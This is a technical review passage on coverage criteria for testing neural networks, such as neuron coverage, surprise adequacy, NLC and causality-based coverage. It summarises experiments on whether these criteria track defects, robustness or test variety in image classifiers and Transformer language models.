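An experiment could refute the claim about reliability. Researchers would collect failures from one network with and without coverage guidance, using the same amount of computation each time, and retrain a copy of the network on each set. They would then test both copies on new inputs from the operational profile. If the copy retrained on coverage-guided failures made no fewer mistakes than the other, the claim would be false for that network. Huang and colleagues did not run this experiment and left using test results to reduce defects to future work. They consider diverse tests particularly important when the operational profile is unknown or changing, so a fair experiment would also need to compare the copies under several plausible profiles.

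## Experiments on coverage and defects in image classifiers

From 2019 to 2022, several research groups studied whether coverage is related to defects in image classifiers. Most of their results are evidence against neuron coverage and the criteria derived from it, but the groups tested different claims, and some criteria were sensitive to adversarial images.

In an early objection, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued that coverage criteria borrowed from software can mislead because neural networks differ fundamentally from programs that people write. These criteria divide a network's behaviour into many small cells. In preliminary experiments, adversarial examples lay throughout the cells, while natural images filled them only sparsely. The researchers concluded that earlier tools probably found failures because they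 searched for adversarial examples, not because they reached high coverage.

### Failures without new coverage, and new coverage without failures

The running example shows how this can happen once it has an output layer. Suppose the value of the first output neuron is twice the output of $n_{3,1}$, and the value of the second equals the output of $n_{3,3}$. Suppose also that the second label is correct for all four of these inputs:

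| Input | Outputs of layer 3 | Output neurons | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (3, 0, 8) | (6, 8) | second |
| (0.1, 1) | (3.7, 0, 6.7) | (7.4, 6.7) | first |
| (−0.1, 1) | (2.3, 0, 9.3) | (4.6, 9.3) | second |
| (0, 100) | (300, 0, 800) | (600, 800) | second |

The input (0.1, 1) is an adversarial example only 0.1 away from (0, 1). It activates the same hidden neurons as (0, 1), so it adds nothing to neuron coverage or even to safety coverage, which requires one test for every activation pattern. A test suite could therefore achieve full safety coverage and still miss this failure.

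Finer cells don't solve the problem, because k-multisection coverage can rise by the same amount for a failure and for a harmless change. With the training ranges of 0 to 10 and the four sections per neuron from the earlier example, the misclassified input (0.1, 1) reaches one section that (0, 1) did not, because $n_{3,3}$ falls below 7.5. The correctly classified input (−0.1, 1) also reaches one new section, because $n_{3,1}$ falls below 2.5.

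The input (0, 100) pushes four of the six hidden neurons above their training maximum of 10, so this one test achieves 67% strong activation coverage. Although the input is strange, the label doesn't change, and the test reveals no failure.

### Suites of equal size

Chen and colleagues tested whether test suites with higher coverage reveal more failures than other suites of the same size. They used nine combinations of network and dataset. Six involved image classifiers: LeNet-5 on MNIST, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), and VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The other three involved two steering networks, Dave and Chauffeur, and a speech recogniser. The experiments ran for more than six months.

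For each image classifier, the researchers created adversarial images with four attacks. They then drew 500 suites for each attack, mixing ordinary and adversarial images in random proportions, and calculated the rank correlation between a suite's coverage and its share of adversarial images. They did the same for the steering networks with two ways of altering road images, and for the speech recogniser with one attack on recordings. That makes 29 cases. Suites of 100, 500 and 1,000 tests led to the same conclusions, and these are the results for 1,000:

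| Criterion | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Cases of 0.4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.5 | −0.86 | 0.34 | 0 of 29 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | −0.98 | 0.53 | 2 of 29 |
| K-multisection, k = 1,000 | −0.99 | 0.58 | 1 of 29 |
| Neuron boundary | −0.67 | 0.79 | 3 of 29 |
| Strong activation | −0.65 | 0.81 | 5 of 29 |

Chen and colleagues call a correlation moderate if it is at least 0.4. Neuron coverage never reached that level. Strong activation coverage did best of the five criteria, but it reached 0.4 in only about one case in six. Surprise coverage, a newer criterion that compares a network's response to a test with its responses to the training data, reached 0.4 in 13 cases. Counting wrong answers instead of adversarial images led to the same conclusions.

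The results depend heavily on how the researchers altered the images. On ResNet-20, the correlation for strong activation coverage was 0.72 with FGSM, the attack that shifts every pixel by the same small amount, but only 0.06 to 0.14 with the other three attacks. Unlike FGSM, those three are designed to keep the change to an image small. Chen and colleagues suggest that FGSM images therefore lie further from ordinary ones and more easily push neurons beyond their training range, as (0, 100) does in the running example.

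On Dave, the same criterion had a correlation of 0.53 when the researchers blocked out parts of the road image and −0.65 when they changed the lighting. If a tester saw only one of these results, whether they recommended the criterion would depend on which one they saw.

The method's rank correlations detect only relationships that keep rising or keep falling. A criterion that measures variety might be highest for suites that are half ordinary and half adversarial. The correlation could then be close to zero even though coverage reflected variety well. This could explain some of the values near zero, but not the −0.99 for k-multisection coverage on Chauffeur.

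Chen and colleagues also drew suites containing only natural inputs. Of the 61 correlations between coverage and wrong answers, none reached 0.4, and about three-quarters were not statistically significant. The scarcity of natural failures may explain the weak correlations for LeNet-5, which is 98.7% accurate, but this explanation is less convincing for the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, which misclassified 29% to 35% of natural images. A suite of 1,000 inputs contained about 300 failures for these networks, yet no correlation for the five criteria in the table exceeded 0.19.

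In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2023) cite several other studies that found a positive correlation between coverage and defects when test suites included adversarial inputs, but no significant correlation on natural test sets. They point out that most adversarial inputs are unrealistic. A criterion that responds to them may therefore not help find the failures that users will meet.

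### Adding coverage to an attack

Coverage could still be useful as a goal for generating tests. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), using eight networks with 478 to 563,210 neurons. Four classified MNIST digits, two classified CIFAR-10 photographs and two steered a car.

The researchers started from two standard attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a small change that alters the label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated small steps that increase the network's error, while staying within a distance limit. To each attack they added a term that favours even activations. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the full objective is

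$$\min_\delta \; \alpha \cdot L(h(x+\delta), y) + \|\delta\|_\infty + \lambda \sum_l div(out_l(x+\delta),\, U)$$

where δ is the change to the image x. The first term falls as the network h moves away from the correct label y, and α sets its weight. The second term keeps the change small. The third measures how far the outputs of each targeted layer are from U, a uniform distribution in which all neurons have the same output. In layer 3 of the running example, outputs of (3, 0, 8) would be penalised more than outputs of (4, 3, 4). With λ at zero, this is an ordinary attack, and higher values put more weight on activating quiet neurons.

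The added term promotes evenness, which usually, but not always, raises neuron coverage. At a threshold of 0.2, coverage rose by an average of 17% from its original level. On one of the steering networks, coverage at a threshold of 0.75 fell by 16%.

Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 suites of 100 images each, varying the attack strength, the targeted layer and λ. As λ rose from 0 to 100,000, the average share of successful attacks fell from 65% to 35%.

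They then calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of mislabelled images for each of the 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold. For the steering networks, they divided the angles into two-degree intervals and treated these as labels. Only two correlations reached 0.7, the level Harel-Canada and colleagues had set for a strong correlation, and 33 were negative.

Both strong correlations came from the Carlini-Wagner attack on the same digit classifier, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of zero, the same classifier and attack had a correlation of −0.67. Results were more favourable for ResNet56, one of the CIFAR-10 networks, which had correlations between 0.52 and 0.59 in five of its eight combinations.

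The experiment shows that adding a coverage goal to an attack that already finds failures usually makes it find fewer. This doesn't mean that high coverage prevents failures, because the added goal competes with the attack, and many other goals would weaken it too. Each correlation also pools attacks of different strengths. A stronger attack may raise both coverage and the number of failures, which could account for some of the positive correlations. RNN-Test also found little benefit from adding coverage to an effective attack on recurrent networks.

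### Stranger images and too many eights

Harel-Canada and colleagues also measured how higher coverage affected the images. One of their measures of naturalness was the Fréchet inception distance, which compares how a standard image network responds to two sets of images. A lower distance from the original images means the new ones look more natural. They left out MNIST because the measure suits natural photographs better than digits.

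In 24 of the remaining 32 combinations, suites with higher coverage tended to be further from the original images. The paper's table shows negative correlations for the other eight, the strongest −0.31, although its text describes the effect as invariable. In one comparison, a suite with 29% coverage had a distance of 0.10, and one with 33% coverage had a distance of 2.96.

They found worse distortions in the output of earlier tools. DeepXplore and DeepTest, a similar tool for driving networks, had turned many road scenes completely white but kept the original steering angle as the correct answer. Nobody could work out a steering angle from a white image, so a wrong answer on one is not a meaningful failure.

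Higher coverage can also make a test suite less balanced. In a digit classifier, images of 8 tend to activate the most neurons and images of 6 the fewest. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 300 correctly classified images, 30 of each digit, and altered them to increase coverage by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of them as 8. Pushing images towards 8 was an easy way to activate more neurons, but it produced a suite with many similar mistakes.

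The wider evidence is weaker than the abstract's claim that higher coverage leads to more biased predictions. Only 21 of the 64 correlations between coverage and balance were negative, and the averages across networks were slightly positive for both attacks at all four thresholds. The digit experiment also contains an error. The researchers report a balance score of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with 45% of the labels in one class, their formula cannot give a score below 0.30.

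Harel-Canada and colleagues give another reason to doubt neuron coverage. Pei and colleagues had assumed that each neuron detects its own feature of the input, but visualisations of real networks show single neurons responding to mixtures, such as cats, foxes and cars. Activating such a neuron with a picture of a cat does not test how the network handles cars. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the only goal of test generation, though they do not call it useless. They recommend combining the search for failures with naturalness and balance.

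### Retraining and robustness

Developers might accept less natural tests if coverage made networks more robust. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined whether it does in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, using 100 image classifiers. They trained 25 networks from four families (LeNet, VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet) on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They then attacked each network with three methods and retrained it separately on each set of adversarial examples, which produced the other 75. The study took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

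The researchers measured robustness with the CLEVER score, which estimates how far an input can move before the label changes, and the Lipschitz constant, which bounds how sharply the network's output can change. A more robust network has a higher CLEVER score and a lower Lipschitz constant.

In the first comparison, neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER scores, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Strong activation coverage had a weak positive correlation with the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. But Dong and colleagues used the same standard test set for every network trained on a dataset, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether better testing makes a network more robust. A network may have many inactive neurons because of its architecture, no matter how carefully it has been tested.

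Their second comparison is more relevant. For each retrained network, they measured how much coverage the adversarial examples added to the standard test set and how much robustness changed. Added coverage was not positively correlated with the improvement in robustness under any criterion, and for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10 the correlation was negative. However, they generated all the examples with ordinary attacks rather than choosing them for coverage, and they did not retrain a matching set of networks on the same number of randomly chosen inputs.

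The Lipschitz constant calculated here is also a rough measure. The method finds the most that each layer could amplify a change and multiplies these figures together. In the running example, the two hidden layers can amplify the largest change in their inputs by factors of at most 5 and 14, which gives 70. But the outputs of layer 3 never change by more than 24 times the largest change in the network's input, because no single change is amplified by the maximum factor in both layers. The gap between the calculated and true values can differ from one network to another, which might hide a real relationship with coverage.

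Dong and colleagues suggest that there was no improvement because retraining can change the whole network, which may then behave like a new one with new weaknesses. When a test reveals a bug in an ordinary program, by contrast, a developer fixes that bug and leaves the rest of the code alone.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, retrained networks on coverage-guided tests and, for comparison, on inputs generated by the Carlini-Wagner and PGD attacks. They used eight networks and three datasets. The coverage-guided tests came from several tools, including DeepXplore and DeepHunter, which alters images at random and uses coverage as feedback.

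They found no consistent relationship between coverage and a network's accuracy on adversarial examples. A search guided by coverage could find adversarial examples, but effective adversarial examples did not necessarily raise coverage. In the running example, (0.1, 1) does not raise it either. Retraining on either coverage-guided tests or PGD examples made networks more robust to that kind of input but not to the other. The two methods therefore seem to find different weaknesses.

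The coverage-guided tools usually made larger and more visible changes than the attacks did. Yan and colleagues compare such tests to inputs that break a program's own input rules. The comparison suits a road scene that has turned white, but it is less convincing for some of DeepHunter's changes, which include blur, rotation and different brightness. A camera can produce a darker or blurred image by itself, whereas the precise noise of a PGD attack is unlikely to occur by accident, so the smaller change is not always the more realistic test.

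Yang and colleagues repeated the study with a larger network, higher-resolution images and more methods of generating tests. They also made the retraining process more like normal development. They confirmed that the coverage-guided methods were less effective than gradient-based attacks, both at finding failures and at improving robustness.

Yang and colleagues then investigated why retraining on attacks does not repair the failures found by coverage-guided tests. Yan and colleagues had attributed this to the types of change each method can make. A gradient-based attack can only make changes for which it can calculate a gradient, while a coverage-guided tool can also make others. Yang and colleagues restricted the coverage-guided methods to the types of change that a gradient-based attack can make, but retraining on attacks still did not repair the failures.

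This is the best argument in these studies for using coverage-guided tests alongside attacks, but it doesn't show that the benefit comes from coverage, because attacks and coverage-guided tools differ in how they alter images as well as in the feedback they use. To isolate the effect of coverage, researchers would have to run the same tool with the same alterations but without coverage feedback, as Huang and colleagues did when they compared targeted with random mutation in testRNN.

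The main studies compare as follows:

| Study | Networks and data | Criteria | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 100 networks; MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Neuron coverage, five from DeepGauge, surprise | Does added coverage go with more robustness after retraining? | No positive correlation |
| Harel-Canada and colleagues | 8 networks; MNIST, CIFAR-10, driving | Neuron coverage | Does coverage help as a goal for an attack? | Strong positive correlation in 2 of 64 combinations |
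| Yan and colleagues | 8 networks; 3 datasets | Neuron coverage, several from DeepGauge, surprise | Do coverage-guided tests find failures and improve robustness? | Yes, but only robustness to similar tests |
| Chen and colleagues | 9 combinations of network and dataset | Neuron coverage, four from DeepGauge, surprise; SS in one small experiment | Do equal-sized suites with higher coverage contain more failures? | Rarely, except for surprise coverage |
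| Yang and colleagues | Adds a larger network and higher-resolution images | Neuron coverage and related criteria | Do the findings of Yan and colleagues hold up? | Yes |

The results for different criteria are not independent. Dong and colleagues found that neuron, k-multisection and top-k coverage rise and fall together, as do neuron boundary and strong activation coverage. Yan and colleagues also found correlations between most criteria. So if neuron coverage fails on a network, a similar failure of top-k coverage there adds little new evidence.

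### Criteria that respond to unusual images

Most of the favourable results involve the criteria that count values outside the training range. Chen and colleagues found that strong activation coverage had the most moderate or strong correlations among the five criteria they studied. It was also the only criterion with a positive correlation in the first comparison by Dong and colleagues. Usman and colleagues' experiment with adversarial images also favoured the boundary criteria over neuron coverage.

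These results are consistent with the negative ones if the criteria detect unusual inputs rather than wrong answers. FGSM changes images more than the other attacks do, so its images are both unusual and often misclassified. An attack that makes the smallest possible change produces a wrong answer with little unusual activity inside the network. A tester could still use strong activation coverage to pick out odd images for a person to inspect, who would then decide whether the label is wrong. The criterion would miss failures on images that produce ordinary activations.

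Suite size may explain the favourable results in *DeepGauge*, but such results also depend on how researchers decide which suites are better. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, reviewed the experiments behind NLC, a newer criterion based on the distribution of neuron values in each layer. They question the ranking of test suites that those experiments treated as correct when judging NLC. If that ranking is wrong, a criterion can agree with it perfectly and still be a poor guide to defects.

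### SS coverage and the LSTM criteria

There is much less evidence on the criteria modelled on MC/DC. Dong, Harel-Canada, Yan and their colleagues tested none of them. Chen and colleagues tested only SS coverage, in the small experiment on VGG-16 that gave a correlation of −0.54 with the share of adversarial images. None of these studies tested VS, SV or VV coverage.

The negative correlation is evidence against using SS coverage to judge an existing suite of separate images. It is less relevant to DeepConcolic, which creates a new test close to an old one so that the two differ in a single condition neuron. The experiment hardly tested SS coverage on such pairs. The most likely candidates were an ordinary image and its own adversarial version, but Chen and colleagues drew their suites at random from 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 adversarial ones. Even a suite with 500 of each would contain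 only about 25 of these pairs on average, out of almost 500,000 possible pairs of tests.

*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) compared coverage across LeNet, VGG and ResNet networks of different depths and examined how MC/DC-style coverage changes with dataset size. These measurements can help testers interpret a coverage rate, but they don't show whether a test suite with a higher rate reveals more failures.

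The evidence is even more limited for recurrent networks. Chen and colleagues tested a recurrent speech recogniser and Chauffeur, which is partly recurrent, but measured both only with surprise coverage and criteria designed for feedforward networks. On the speech recogniser, neuron coverage had a correlation of −0.79 with the share of adversarial recordings. This confirms that neuron coverage is a poor measure for that network, but does not show how well boundary, step-wise or temporal coverage would work, which track the network's memory from step to step.

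The best evidence on those three criteria is still testRNN's own comparison, in which targeted mutation found between 3% and 19% more adversarial tests than random mutation. That experiment evaluated coverage as a guide for generating tests. To check whether the criteria also measure the quality of a test suite, researchers could draw several hundred equal-sized suites of natural sequences, such as film reviews, and compare each suite's coverage with the number of distinct mistakes it reveals.

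## Newer criteria and language models

Critics of neuron coverage have proposed newer criteria that compare a test's activations with those of the training data, or measure how the neurons in a layer vary together. The evidence suggests that these criteria track the variety of a test suite better than its ability to reveal errors.

### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, argued that networks are more likely to fail on inputs unlike their training data. They record the values of the neurons for each input as a list, the activation trace, and measure how far a test's trace lies from the training traces. For classifiers, the distance-based version is

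$$DSA(x) = \frac{\|\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_a)\|}{\|\alpha(x_a) - \alpha(x_b)\|}$$

where α(x) is the trace of test x. Among the training inputs that the network labels the same way as x, $x_a$ has the trace nearest to that of x. Among those with other labels, $x_b$ has the trace nearest to that of $x_a$.

In the running example, keep the output layer from the previous section and use layer 3 as the trace. Suppose the training set contains only (0, 1), with the second label, and (1, 1), with the first. Their traces are (3, 0, 8) and (10, 15, 0), which are 18.4 apart. Three tests then have these values:

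| Test | Trace | Label | Distance to $x_a$ | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, 1) | (2.3, 0, 9.3) | second, correct | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| (0.1, 1) | (3.7, 0, 6.7) | first, wrong | 17.6 | 0.96 |
| (0, 100) | (300, 0, 800) | second, correct | 845.9 | 46 |

Unlike k-multisection coverage, surprise distinguishes the first two tests, because it compares (0.1, 1) with the training input that has the same wrong label, and their traces are far apart. But the test with the highest surprise has the correct label.

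A second version takes the negative logarithm of the estimated density of training traces around the new one. It also works for tasks without classes, such as steering.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo turn surprise into a coverage rate by choosing an upper bound, dividing the range below it into equal intervals and counting the intervals that contain a test. With a bound of 2 and ten intervals, the three tests cover two of the ten intervals, or 20%, because (0, 100) lies beyond the bound. The bound is necessary because an input can be arbitrarily surprising but irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier. A test suite scores well if its inputs range from familiar to unfamiliar.

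Retraining on adversarial examples with a wider range of surprise improved accuracy on such examples by up to 77.5%. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, surprise coverage measured existing test suites better than older criteria did, though not reliably. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether both versions of surprise coverage, and several older criteria, correlated with the number of faults that sets of inputs revealed. No criterion had a consistently significant correlation across networks, datasets and set sizes.

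### NLC: how a layer's outputs spread

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) object that most criteria treat neurons as independent and reduce their continuous outputs to a few states. They want a criterion to reflect the values, correlations, distribution and density of the outputs. It should also be able to use training data, run as matrix operations, update with little computation after each test and need no settings. They judge that none of twelve earlier criteria meets all eight requirements.

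Their own criterion, NLC (short for "neural coverage"), is based on covariance, which measures whether two neurons tend to rise and fall together. For neurons i and j, it is

$$\varsigma_{i,j} = E[(n_i - E[n_i])(n_j - E[n_j])]$$

where E is the average over the test suite. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, which measures how widely its output spreads. NLC adds up the absolute values for all pairs of neurons in a layer, divides by the square of the layer's size $m_l$, and sums over layers:

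$$NLC = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\varsigma^l_{i,j}|$$

Take only $n_{3,1}$ and $n_{3,3}$, the two neurons that determine the label in the running example, and treat them as a complete layer:

| Test suite | Variances | Covariance | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), (−0.1, 1) | 0.12, 0.42 | −0.23 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1), (1, 1) | 12.25, 16 | −14 | 14.06 |
| (0, 1), (1, 1), (0.1, 1) | 9.91, 12.29 | −11.01 | 11.06 |
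| (0, 1), (1, 1), (0, 100) | 19,151, 140,814 | 51,908 | 65,945 |

In the second row, for example, the two outputs are (3, 8) and (10, 0). The first values each lie 3.5 from their average and the second values each lie 4 from theirs, so the sum is 12.25 + 16 + 14 + 14 = 56.25, and a quarter of that is 14.06.

The first two rows show that NLC reflects variety: two nearly identical tests score 0.25, while two different ones score 14.06. Running each test a thousand times would change neither score, so a tester cannot raise NLC just by adding copies.

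The last two rows show how variety differs from error. Adding the misclassified input (0.1, 1) lowers NLC, because that input's outputs lie between those of the other two tests. Adding (0, 100), which the network labels correctly, multiplies NLC by more than 4,000. An input is misclassified when it falls on the wrong side of a decision boundary, which can happen without any unusual activation.

### The evidence for NLC

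To test whether NLC tracks variety, Yuan and colleagues compared standard image test sets with two artificial suites, which they made by adding slight random noise to only 100 of the images. One suite was as large as the test set and the other ten times larger. They expected the test set to score highest and the smaller artificial suite lowest.

NLC gave this order for all six image classifiers. On a ResNet50 network for CIFAR-10, the test set raised NLC by 1.03 over its value on the training data, while the larger artificial suite raised it by 0.47 and the smaller by 0.05. K-multisection coverage with k = 100 rose least for the real images, by 8.5 percentage points, compared with 28.4 for the larger artificial suite and 27.0 for the smaller. NLC also gave the expected order in similar experiments on an LSTM for film reviews and two image generators.

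Yuan and colleagues also tested how the criteria respond to errors. Adversarial examples made from the training images raised NLC more than ordinary test images did, but they also raised neuron boundary and strong activation coverage. The researchers therefore altered 1,000 test images with the same attacks while keeping the labels unchanged. With one of the two attacks, these harmless images raised neuron boundary and strong activation coverage more than the full test set of 10,000 images did, so these two criteria evidently responded to the alteration itself. NLC rose less for the harmless images than for the test set, as the researchers expected, but the test set was much larger. Comparing equal numbers of harmless and misclassified images would have isolated the effect of error more clearly.

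NLC did best as a guide for generating tests. Starting from 1,000 images, a tool changed brightness, rotated or blurred them, and kept mutants that raised coverage. These are the results for ResNet50:

| Guidance | CIFAR-10: failures / tests kept | ImageNet: failures / tests kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 |
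| Neuron boundary coverage | 8 / 10 | 5 / 6 |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 |

The images from the NLC search were also closer to natural images, as measured by Fréchet inception distance, and on ImageNet the failures covered 732 classes, compared with 595 for random mutation.

The comparison with random mutation is not entirely fair, though. In the published algorithm, the guided search may try up to 50 mutants before it keeps one, while random mutation keeps the first. So the guided search can use far more computation per test. It also rejects mutants that change an image too much, a check that random mutation skips. A fairer baseline would apply the same check and use the same computing time.

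### Objections to NLC

In January 2026, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues published a critical review of NLC. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped develop surprise adequacy, one of the criteria that Yuan and colleagues had judged inferior to NLC.

The reviewers argue that NLC is not a coverage criterion in the usual sense. Adding tests should never reduce coverage, but it can reduce NLC, as adding (0.1, 1) did in the worked example. Yuan and colleagues anticipated this, so their tool updates NLC only when a new test increases it. The result depends on the order of the tests. If (0, 1) and (1, 1) come first, the tool ignores (0.1, 1) and NLC stays at 14.06. If (0.1, 1) comes second, the tool keeps all three tests and NLC ends at 11.06. When the reviewers shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest value was up to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.4% on ImageNet.

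NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to judge what share of the work is done. Yuan and colleagues defended this choice in their original paper, reasonably warning that even 100% neuron coverage leaves most combinations of neuron values unexamined. They advised developers to make NLC as high as they can, but this does not give developers a rule for when to stop.

The reviewers object on mathematical grounds that adding up covariances discards their structure. Suppose three neurons each have a variance of 4. In one suite, the first and second neurons have a covariance of 1, and so do the second and third. In another, only the first and third are correlated, with a covariance of 2. The neurons are related in different ways, but the entries of the covariance matrix add up to 16 in both cases.

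Kim, Humbatova and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume that the outputs fill. It distinguishes these two suites, with values of 56 and 48. Its serious drawback is that it is zero whenever a suite has no more tests than the layer has neurons, or if a single neuron never changes. Both two-test suites in the worked example would score zero, and a layer of 4,096 neurons would need at least 4,097 tests to score above zero. The reviewers acknowledge that the determinant takes more computation and does not solve the problems of order and falling values.

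Finally, they object to the definition's sum over layers. In their experiments, the final layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so NLC reflected little of the other layers. They recommend reporting each layer separately.

The review also questions the study of test-suite quality because Yuan and colleagues assumed which suites should score higher. Noisy copies of 100 images may look varied to a network even if they look alike to a person. By one measure, which compares average neuron activations, noisy suites built from 100 randomly chosen images stayed very close to the full test set. But 100 images can have nearly the same average as 10,000 without being as varied. The result shows that the ranking depends on how one defines diversity, but it doesn't show that the noisy suites were equally diverse.

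The reviewers created 101 faulty versions of a network. The ordinary test set detected 44 of them, and images altered without changing their labels detected 46. This contradicts the assumption that such alterations make a weaker suite, although a difference of two is small. The reviewers also point out that a suite of only rare cases may reveal many faults while covering little of a network's normal behaviour.

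The reviewers agree that the test generation study was properly designed and that NLC could be useful for guiding a generator. NLC's lack of a maximum matters less for this use, because a generator needs only a signal of which mutant to keep.

### Causality-based coverage

Two neurons can be correlated without influencing each other, since both may respond to the same input feature. The thesis *Causality driven interpretation and inspection of deep learning systems* argues that such spurious relationships can mislead conventional testing methods and proposes a criterion based on causal relationships. In *DL_CC*, Zhenlan Ji published code for a causality-aware criterion.

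Ren and colleagues describe how it works. The criterion treats each connection between neurons in adjacent layers as a possible cause and effect. It then checks whether the suite's activations reveal that connection:

1. For a connection from neuron x to neuron y, it finds the other neurons that feed into y.
2. It reduces their values, with the largest reductions for those that vary most closely with x.
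3. It recalculates y and tests statistically whether y still depends on x. If so, the suite has recovered the connection.

The coverage rate is the share of the network's connections that the suite recovers:

$$CC = \frac{|E \cap \hat{E}|}{|E|}$$

where E is the set of actual connections and Ê the set recovered from the tests.

Like SS coverage, this criterion is meant to separate the effect of one neuron from that of its neighbours, but it uses statistics from the whole suite instead of a single pair of tests. Recovering a connection does not show that its weight is right. In the running example, a suite could still recover the connection from $n_{2,3}$ to $n_{3,2}$ if its weight were 5 instead of −5.

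### Errors and noise in language models

Ren and colleagues studied whether these criteria work on Transformer language models. They used BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, LLaMA and T5, which were released between 2018 and 2023 and range from 12 million to 7 billion parameters. Four of the six tasks involved classification: sorting news, judging the sentiment of reviews, matching questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other two were translation and summarisation.

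The study covers six criteria: neuron coverage, k-multisection, neuron boundary, strong activation, NLC and causality-based coverage. The total is given as seven in places, where the version of NLC that updates only upwards is listed separately. For each text, the researchers averaged each neuron's value over all the tokens (the words or parts of words that the model reads). This makes the calculation manageable but can hide local effects. In a text of 128 tokens, changing a neuron's value by 1 at a single token moves its average by less than 0.01.

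Their main experiment includes the control that many earlier studies lacked. They began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered texts that it misclassified or 5,000 similarly altered texts that it still classified correctly. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" left the label unchanged, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" produced an error. If coverage detects errors, adding the misclassified texts should raise it much more than adding the correctly classified ones.

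It barely did. These are the increases in percentage points, with noise first and errors second:

| Criterion | Decoder-only models | Encoder-only models | Encoder-decoder models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 1.9, 4.1 | 2.4, 2.6 | 2.8, 3.0 |
| K-multisection, k = 100 | 3.8, 4.2 | 2.8, 2.9 | 4.2, 4.4 |
| Neuron boundary | 21.6, 22.1 | 19.3, 19.8 | 20.8, 19.9 |
| Strong activation | 21.8, 22.6 | 19.4, 20.1 | 20.6, 20.9 |
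| Causality-based | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.7, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.6 |

Decoder-only models such as GPT-2 generate text one token at a time. Encoder-only models such as BERT turn text into an internal representation, and T5 combines the two designs.

Ren and colleagues report that errors added 0.32% extra coverage on average, although a calculation elsewhere in their results gives 0.28%. For strong activation and causality-based coverage, the difference was statistically significant in all three groups, so it is probably real. But a tester could not tell from a 20-point rise in strong activation coverage whether the new texts contained 5,000 errors or none.

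The original NLC fell whenever the researchers added misclassified texts, as it did in the worked example. The upward-only version sometimes rose, but the difference between errors and noise was not significant for either version.

### Variety in language tests

The criteria did better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues repeated Yuan and colleagues' noisy-copy experiment with texts, and checked whether each criterion ranked the original suite first, the larger noisy suite second and the smaller one last. This order held for 26 of 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model on the classification tasks, and for 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation.

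NLC was the least successful criterion, with its two versions together producing the expected order in three of six classification cases. But the original version always scored the varied suite highest by a wide margin, and its only error was ranking the smaller noisy suite above the larger one. Both noisy suites come from a small subset of the texts, so it is debatable whether the larger one is more varied. The expected order partly favours criteria whose scores rise with the number of tests, which is the weakness NLC was designed to avoid.

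A second experiment tested the effect of class balance by comparing suites of 2,500 texts of one class, 5,000 texts of the same class, and 5,000 texts split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. On Llama-2, neuron boundary coverage was 31.3% for the first suite, 32.7% for the second, and 45.0% for the third. Since the second and third suites were the same size, the increase between them reflects variety.

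### Guidance and its computational demands

Ren and colleagues also generated 10,000 texts from 1,000 starting texts by substituting synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. With random mutation, 1,589 of the results were adversarial. Guiding the mutation by neuron coverage produced 1,604, by neuron boundary coverage 1,815, and by strong activation coverage 1,801. Keeping mutants that raised any of the three produced 2,045. Combining the criteria therefore gained 4.56 percentage points over random mutation, which matches the figure in the paper's abstract but not the 3.35% in its introduction.

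Calculating the three criteria took an extra 265 seconds. At its own success rate, random mutation would have needed about 2,870 more attempts to find 2,045 adversarial texts, which it could have made in those 265 seconds at 11 attempts per second. The study does not report how long random mutation took, so it cannot show whether guidance was worth the computation. It also did not use NLC or causality-based coverage as guides, because they require more computation.

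Coverage is harder to calculate for larger models. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal values for 8,000 queries. They ruled out k-multisection, boundary and surprise coverage because running a model on all its training data would take too long.

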